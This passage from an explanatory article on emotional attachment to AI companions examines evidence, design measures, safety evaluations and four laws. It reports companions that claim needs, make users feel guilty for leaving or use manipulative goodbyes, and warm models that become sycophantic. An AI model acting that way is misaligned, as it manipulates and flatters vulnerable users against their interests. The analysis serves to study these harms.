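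These are correlations, and participants rated Alex after donating. Someone who has just given €8 may infer that she felt close to Alex, and an animal lover may both warm to Alex and give generously. Participants trusted the pessimistic versions of Alex less but donated slightly more after talking to them, perhaps because the conversation made them sad and giving made them feel a little better. A large donation also doesn't show over-reliance, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. But anyone who gave because of Alex's statistics was relying on invented figures.

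Studies of companion users describe stronger bonds but can't measure over-reliance well. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that some users gave considerable weight to a companion's advice about their relationships. One man, unsure where he stood with a woman, asked his companion whether he should still try to spend time with her. Nobody knows the right answer, so his question shows that he depended on the companion's judgement, but not that the judgement was bad.

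Closeness might also make bad advice more harmful without making people follow it more often. Freire and colleagues think current evidence better supports the claim that emotional dependence may magnify the consequences of unsafe replies. The same words may have a stronger emotional effect when they come from a trusted confidant than from an impersonal tool. If Hanna were told that she had to give up running, it might hurt more coming from a chatbot that had followed her training for a year than from a search engine, even if she ignored it.

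To learn how relationships with AI companions become dangerous, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They think attachment could make people more open to harmful suggestions. The court documents may show how a relationship went wrong, but they leave out people who were equally attached and came to no harm. The simulations can show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops, but not how far a real person would follow its suggestions.

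### When closeness could help

Closeness could also lead people to accept good advice that they would otherwise reject. In the invented example, if the agent's accuracy stays at 90 per cent and users follow 90 per cent of its advice instead of 80, they follow nine more pieces of right advice for each extra piece of wrong advice. Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes. Following more advice pays on average if

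share of advice that is right × benefit of following right advice > share that is wrong × harm of following wrong advice

If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, following more of its advice is worthwhile unless wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as right advice does good. At 75 per cent accuracy, that threshold falls to three times. The harm from a bad film recommendation is well below both thresholds, but the harm from a wrong dose of medicine may be far above them.

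In the trivia experiment, trusting the chatbot helped people about as much as it hurt them, but Yazan and colleagues had made it wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, the same trust would probably have raised people's scores. Distrust also hurt people when the chatbot was right, because those who thought a question was too hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer and get the question wrong.

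There are also hints that people accept more good advice, but not more bad advice, from a more familiar agent. In an exploratory analysis of the DeepMind trial, memory increased acceptance of plausible suggestions only, though it did not increase closeness. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly, so people don't accept such advice blindly. In Sen and Lee's study, people who had confided more in Drew changed their minds more when Drew corrected its own false health claim.

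Evidence that closeness improves what people do in everyday life is weaker. Neither Laura, the sociable exercise adviser, nor the virtual workout partner in Lausanne led people to exercise more, but both encouraged a tiring activity. A bond may have more effect on whether people follow advice that takes a single decision, such as seeing a doctor, but neither study tested this.

Closeness should be most useful when advice is right but unwelcome. Hanna didn't want to hear that she should skip her race, and she may have listened partly because the chatbot seemed to care about her. But the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did worse when a correct answer meant contradicting the user, especially when the user was sad. If a chatbot becomes close to people by not contradicting them, it will seldom give them the unwelcome advice that closeness might have helped them accept.

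## What can designers and lawmakers change?

Companies can change how an agent behaves, what they tell users about it and how they test it before release, and lawmakers can require any of these. Few researchers have tested how such measures affect the outcomes that matter most, such as whether people take better advice or still see their friends. Much of the case for them comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

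### Fewer claims of feeling

An agent that claims to have needs gives its user a reason to stay and look after it. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often expressed needs, and that this made them feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Some of these demands were abrupt and felt unnatural, but users could still end up comforting the companion.

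*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, recommends that systems encouraging self-disclosure make it explicit that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, all chatbots could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful. Hanna's chatbot could still show sympathy by saying "That sounds painful", without falsely claiming to know how a bad knee feels.

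No experiment described so far has removed only a chatbot's claims to have feelings. The relationship-seeking agents in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but those agents were also friendlier and probably more sycophantic. Adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues felt less close to the chatbot that pointed out that AI has no feelings, and trusted it only slightly less. However, that chatbot was also stiffer. Removing the claims would therefore probably reduce closeness, but by an unknown amount.

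The measure would make companies' chatbots somewhat less appealing, since few of those adolescents preferred the stiffer chatbot. It would also hinder people who write love stories with a chatbot and want a character with feelings. Outside fiction, it would make agents more honest, even if people became just as attached to them.

### Moderate warmth

Making agents less warm might also make them more accurate, since models trained to be warm made more mistakes. But toning down a very warm chatbot could make it harder to give up, because people in the four-week trial became more attached to a moderately relationship-seeking agent than to the friendliest one. A company would have to test several levels of warmth, and any change might distress users who were attached to the old manner.

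An agent can also stay warm while encouraging users to spend time with other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model answer to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. In it, ChatGPT says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". However, it also claims a feeling by saying it is "really glad" the user enjoys their conversations, and it ends with a question that invites the user to keep talking.

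### Training on long-term ratings

Developers train models partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. If people rate each reply or conversation on its own, training favours whatever pleases them at that moment. In the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking agents lost most of their lead in engagement by the last conversation, so training on ratings from the end of the month would reward friendliness less.

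Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training an agent on people's ratings of a whole month reduces dependence. This training would be slower, because a thousand people who each have 20 conversations in a month can supply 20,000 ratings of single conversations but only 1,000 ratings of the month. A monthly rating also doesn't show which replies helped, and people who dislike the agent may leave before they give one.

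Another weakness of long-term satisfaction as a measure is that someone who has become dependent on an agent may rate it very highly. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, defines dependence by what becomes secondary to the companion as well as by how often someone uses it. Developers could therefore ask users about their sleep, schoolwork and friends, in addition to the agent. A user might give her chatbot full marks but also mention that she has stopped going to her running club.

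### Reminders that the agent is software

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI can correct the mistaken belief that a person is there. This belief matters because the experiments with labels showed that people act differently when they think they are talking to a person. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single notice at the start.

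Most people who use companion apps already know they are talking to software, though. Freire and colleagues note that people may still respond to a program as if it had a human-like mind, even when they know this. The students in Lausanne knew their exercise partner Alex was an AI and still felt that it appreciated them.

Reminders could also hurt. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Laestadius said such people may "feel even more alone" when told that their one source of support isn't human. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was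 sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else", although no reminder had prompted the remark.

The opinion paper doesn't report a new experiment, so the size of this risk is unknown. It calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). A notice that only suggests a break might interrupt a long session without telling a lonely person that the chatbot isn't human.

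### Stated uncertainty

An agent can also tell users how sure it is of each answer. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' population quiz could hardly tell good advice from bad. With a perfect confidence signal, they would have known when to switch.

In practice, a chatbot's signals of confidence are imperfect. If it says it is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 answers and 90 are right, Hanna can use the figure to decide when to see a physiotherapist. If only 60 are right, the figure encourages her to rely too much on the chatbot. If the chatbot hedges every answer, she will probably start to ignore the hedges.

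Giving users extra information can also increase their trust without justifying it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) cite work in which explanations made people trust an AI more even when the explanations didn't reflect how it had reached its answer. They also cite research on showing users a model's step-by-step reasoning, which found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, not on how good the reasoning was.

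### Showing a model's internal shifts

Users normally have to judge an agent by what it writes. Karny and colleagues built an interface that also shows changes inside the model during a chat. Where Kirk and colleagues added a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, this interface only measures how far the activations already point in a given direction:

score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

Here a is the model's activations just before it replies, v is the vector for a trait, a · v is the sum you get by multiplying a and v item by item and adding up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The researchers found vectors for six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, opposite instructions, such as to be sycophantic or to be honest, then subtracted its average activations under one set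 of instructions from its average under the other.

A circular chart beside the chat shows all six scores and updates after each message. A panel below it tracks one trait over the conversation, and a notice marks the trait that has just shifted most. If a user writes that she has been lonely and the romantic score jumps, she can see that effect of her message.

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats, the first without any chart. For the second, the researchers randomly gave people no chart, a fixed chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions, or the full interface. After each chat, people rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers compared those ratings with the model's average scores, with both on a scale from −1 to 1:

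error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

In the first chat, people's predictions of the chatbot's behaviour were typically off by between 0.6 and 0.7, about a third of the scale. They were slightly less accurate after talking to the chatbot than when they had only read its instructions. In the second chat, people with either chart made smaller errors than those without one, by 0.36 standard deviations, and people with the full interface made smaller errors than those with the fixed chart, by 0.32. The charts helped most with a role-playing chatbot, which was harder to predict. People who never saw a chart became more confident in their predictions, although their predictions were no better.

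These gains are modest, and the test favours the interface because the chart and the correct answers both came from the same scores. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy the latest reading. But a participant who watched the chart could still estimate its average.

The scores also may not always be a better guide than the text. One participant ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy because its replies were kind. The model's empathy score had been negative throughout, so this counted as a large error in the study. For someone who wants comfort, kind replies may be what matters. The scores also responded weakly to sycophancy, the trait most likely to spoil advice. Messages designed to make the ordinary assistant sycophantic moved the sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages designed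 to make it empathetic moved the empathy score by 0.66.

The experiment didn't measure whether people followed better advice or became less attached. The calculation takes little computing power. However, a company would have to show customers its model's less flattering tendencies, and users would have to watch a chart while they talked.

### How developers test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

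Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of something this rare. Suppose 15 users in every 10,000 are too attached, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 115 people, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms and that its estimates may change considerably.

In OpenAI's tests, another language model grades whether each reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy dependence (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI later added spoken prompts (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026) and simulated users who respond to the model's replies (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The table shows the share of replies that complied with the policy. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the figures don't show how models behave in ordinary use. Only the two figures in each row are comparable.

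| Test of emotional reliance | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations, October 2025 | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Voice, prompts from real users, July 2026 | 88% | 82% |
| Voice, invented prompts, July 2026 | 72% | 91% |
| Simulated long conversations, August 2026 | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Conversations with under-18s, August 2026 | 93.7% | 92.1% |

OpenAI says that the drop with real users' voice prompts wasn't statistically significant. It explains that invented prompts test clear-cut risks, while real ones are often ambiguous, have a longer history and include persistent attempts to steer the model. Prompts from someone who is slowly becoming dependent are probably more like the real ones.

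Small differences in compliance per reply can add up in a long conversation. If violations were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20 per cent chance of containing at least one at 98.9 per cent compliance (1 − 0.989²⁰) and a 55 per cent chance at 96.1 per cent. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

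The size of an improvement also depends on who judges it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its policy on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in real use. In hard conversations, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Clinicians also differed on what counts as a good reply, agreeing with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across OpenAI's mental health topics.

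OpenAI's rules have since become more explicit. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, or engage in romantic role-play with users under 18.

Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations with its model Claude. The Decoder reports that a later Anthropic study found emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 interactions and dependency in 1 in 2,500. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which count users and messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has mental health sections on self-harm and disordered eating but none headed "emotional reliance".

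The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's tests measure only whether a model violated the policy, when what matters is whether the reply helps or harms the user. A model could pass every test with tactful replies while its users saw less and less of their friends. To detect that, a company would have to randomly assign users to the old or new model and follow them for months, which would delay releases.

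### Socioaffective alignment

An AI system can give users what they want and still be bad for them if it has changed what they want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, propose judging a system by how it behaves in a relationship where it and the user influence each other. Suppose Hanna likes spending Tuesday evenings at her running club, but after six months with a friendly chatbot she would rather stay in and talk to it. The chatbot satisfies her present preferences, but she is worse off by the preferences she had when she started using it.

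The proposal uses basic psychological needs to weigh short-term against long-term well-being, protect people's autonomy, and balance AI companionship against human relationships. It is a framework, so it doesn't specify how many missed club nights would be a concern. Hanna may also have stopped going for a reason unrelated to the AI, such as disliking the new coach.

The main objection is that adults may choose a close relationship with an agent, and a developer should not decide that they need something else. Some people would otherwise have no company. In Harvard Business School's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, Julian De Freitas discusses how companions could offer connection and patient conversation to isolated older people, including those with dementia. He also warns that the features that make companions engaging may endanger vulnerable users,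 for example by reinforcing delusions.

Respect for adults' choices is a good reason not to limit how close they may become to an agent. It is a much weaker reason to allow companions that make people feel guilty for saying goodbye, since few people would choose that. Developers could make agents less relational by default and let adults increase the warmth. In the study with personality sliders, some people likened the chatbot to a close friend even though they had set its manner themselves. But a setting chosen on the first day is a poor guide to what someone would choose after a year, so the agent would have to ask again.

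### Four laws

All four laws below are in force. The first three mainly require companies to give users information. The fourth, China's, also limits what agents do.

| Law | In force since | Main duty concerning these perceptions | What it tries to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with AI | The belief that a person is there |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Tell people who could be misled, and remind known minors every three hours | The same belief, plus long sessions among minors |
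| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Tell all users at the start and every three hours | Social presence and long sessions |
| China, Interim Measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Keep agents' behaviour within set limits | Dependence and manipulation |

The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that the EU rule covers any AI system designed to interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that the system is AI. According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*, the draft guidelines suggested that coding assistants for professionals would probably qualify for this exception, while helpdesk chatbots and robotic pets would not. The European Commission published the final guidelines in July 2026. They aren't legally binding, but Mondaq (2026) reports that breaking the rule itself can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent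 of its worldwide turnover.

The experiments with labels support a duty to disclose AI use, but they don't show that disclosure makes people more careful with advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a reply swayed people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. For some tasks, people follow advice more readily if they think it came from an algorithm.

California's law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't say how to apply this test. For users the operator knows are minors, the reminder must also suggest a break, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. An earlier version, summarised by the California Legislature, would have required reminders for everyone and restricted unpredictable rewards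 and encouragement to use the app more. The final law left out those restrictions, although they better reflected the evidence that manipulative goodbyes keep people talking.

New York requires a notice telling users of AI companions that they are "not communicating with a human". Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The governor described the reminders as a way to "interrupt extended use" in a statement reproduced by Flack Broadcasting.

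The evidence for that is weak. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, so hardly any would have seen a three-hour reminder. The people who do see it spend whole evenings with a companion. They are the least likely to have mistaken the companion for a person, and some may be the isolated users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. Both states also require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which doesn't depend on changing how anyone sees the agent.

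In China, the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published measures on AI companions on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* reports that the final version covers only services that offer sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer service bots and productivity tools. The measures limit how models behave and make providers liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. IAPP, a privacy association, lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the concerns behind the measures, particularly for minors and older adults.

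Experiments give more support to regulating how an agent behaves than to reminding users of a fact they already know. An agent's manner affected attachment in the four-week trial, and manipulative replies delayed people who were trying to end a conversation. But no published trial shows that China's rules have reduced dependence, and some users lost their companions the day the rules took effect. A rule for companion services may miss people who grow close to a general chatbot by accident, like the woman who asked ChatGPT for workout advice and later bought the wedding rings it picked.
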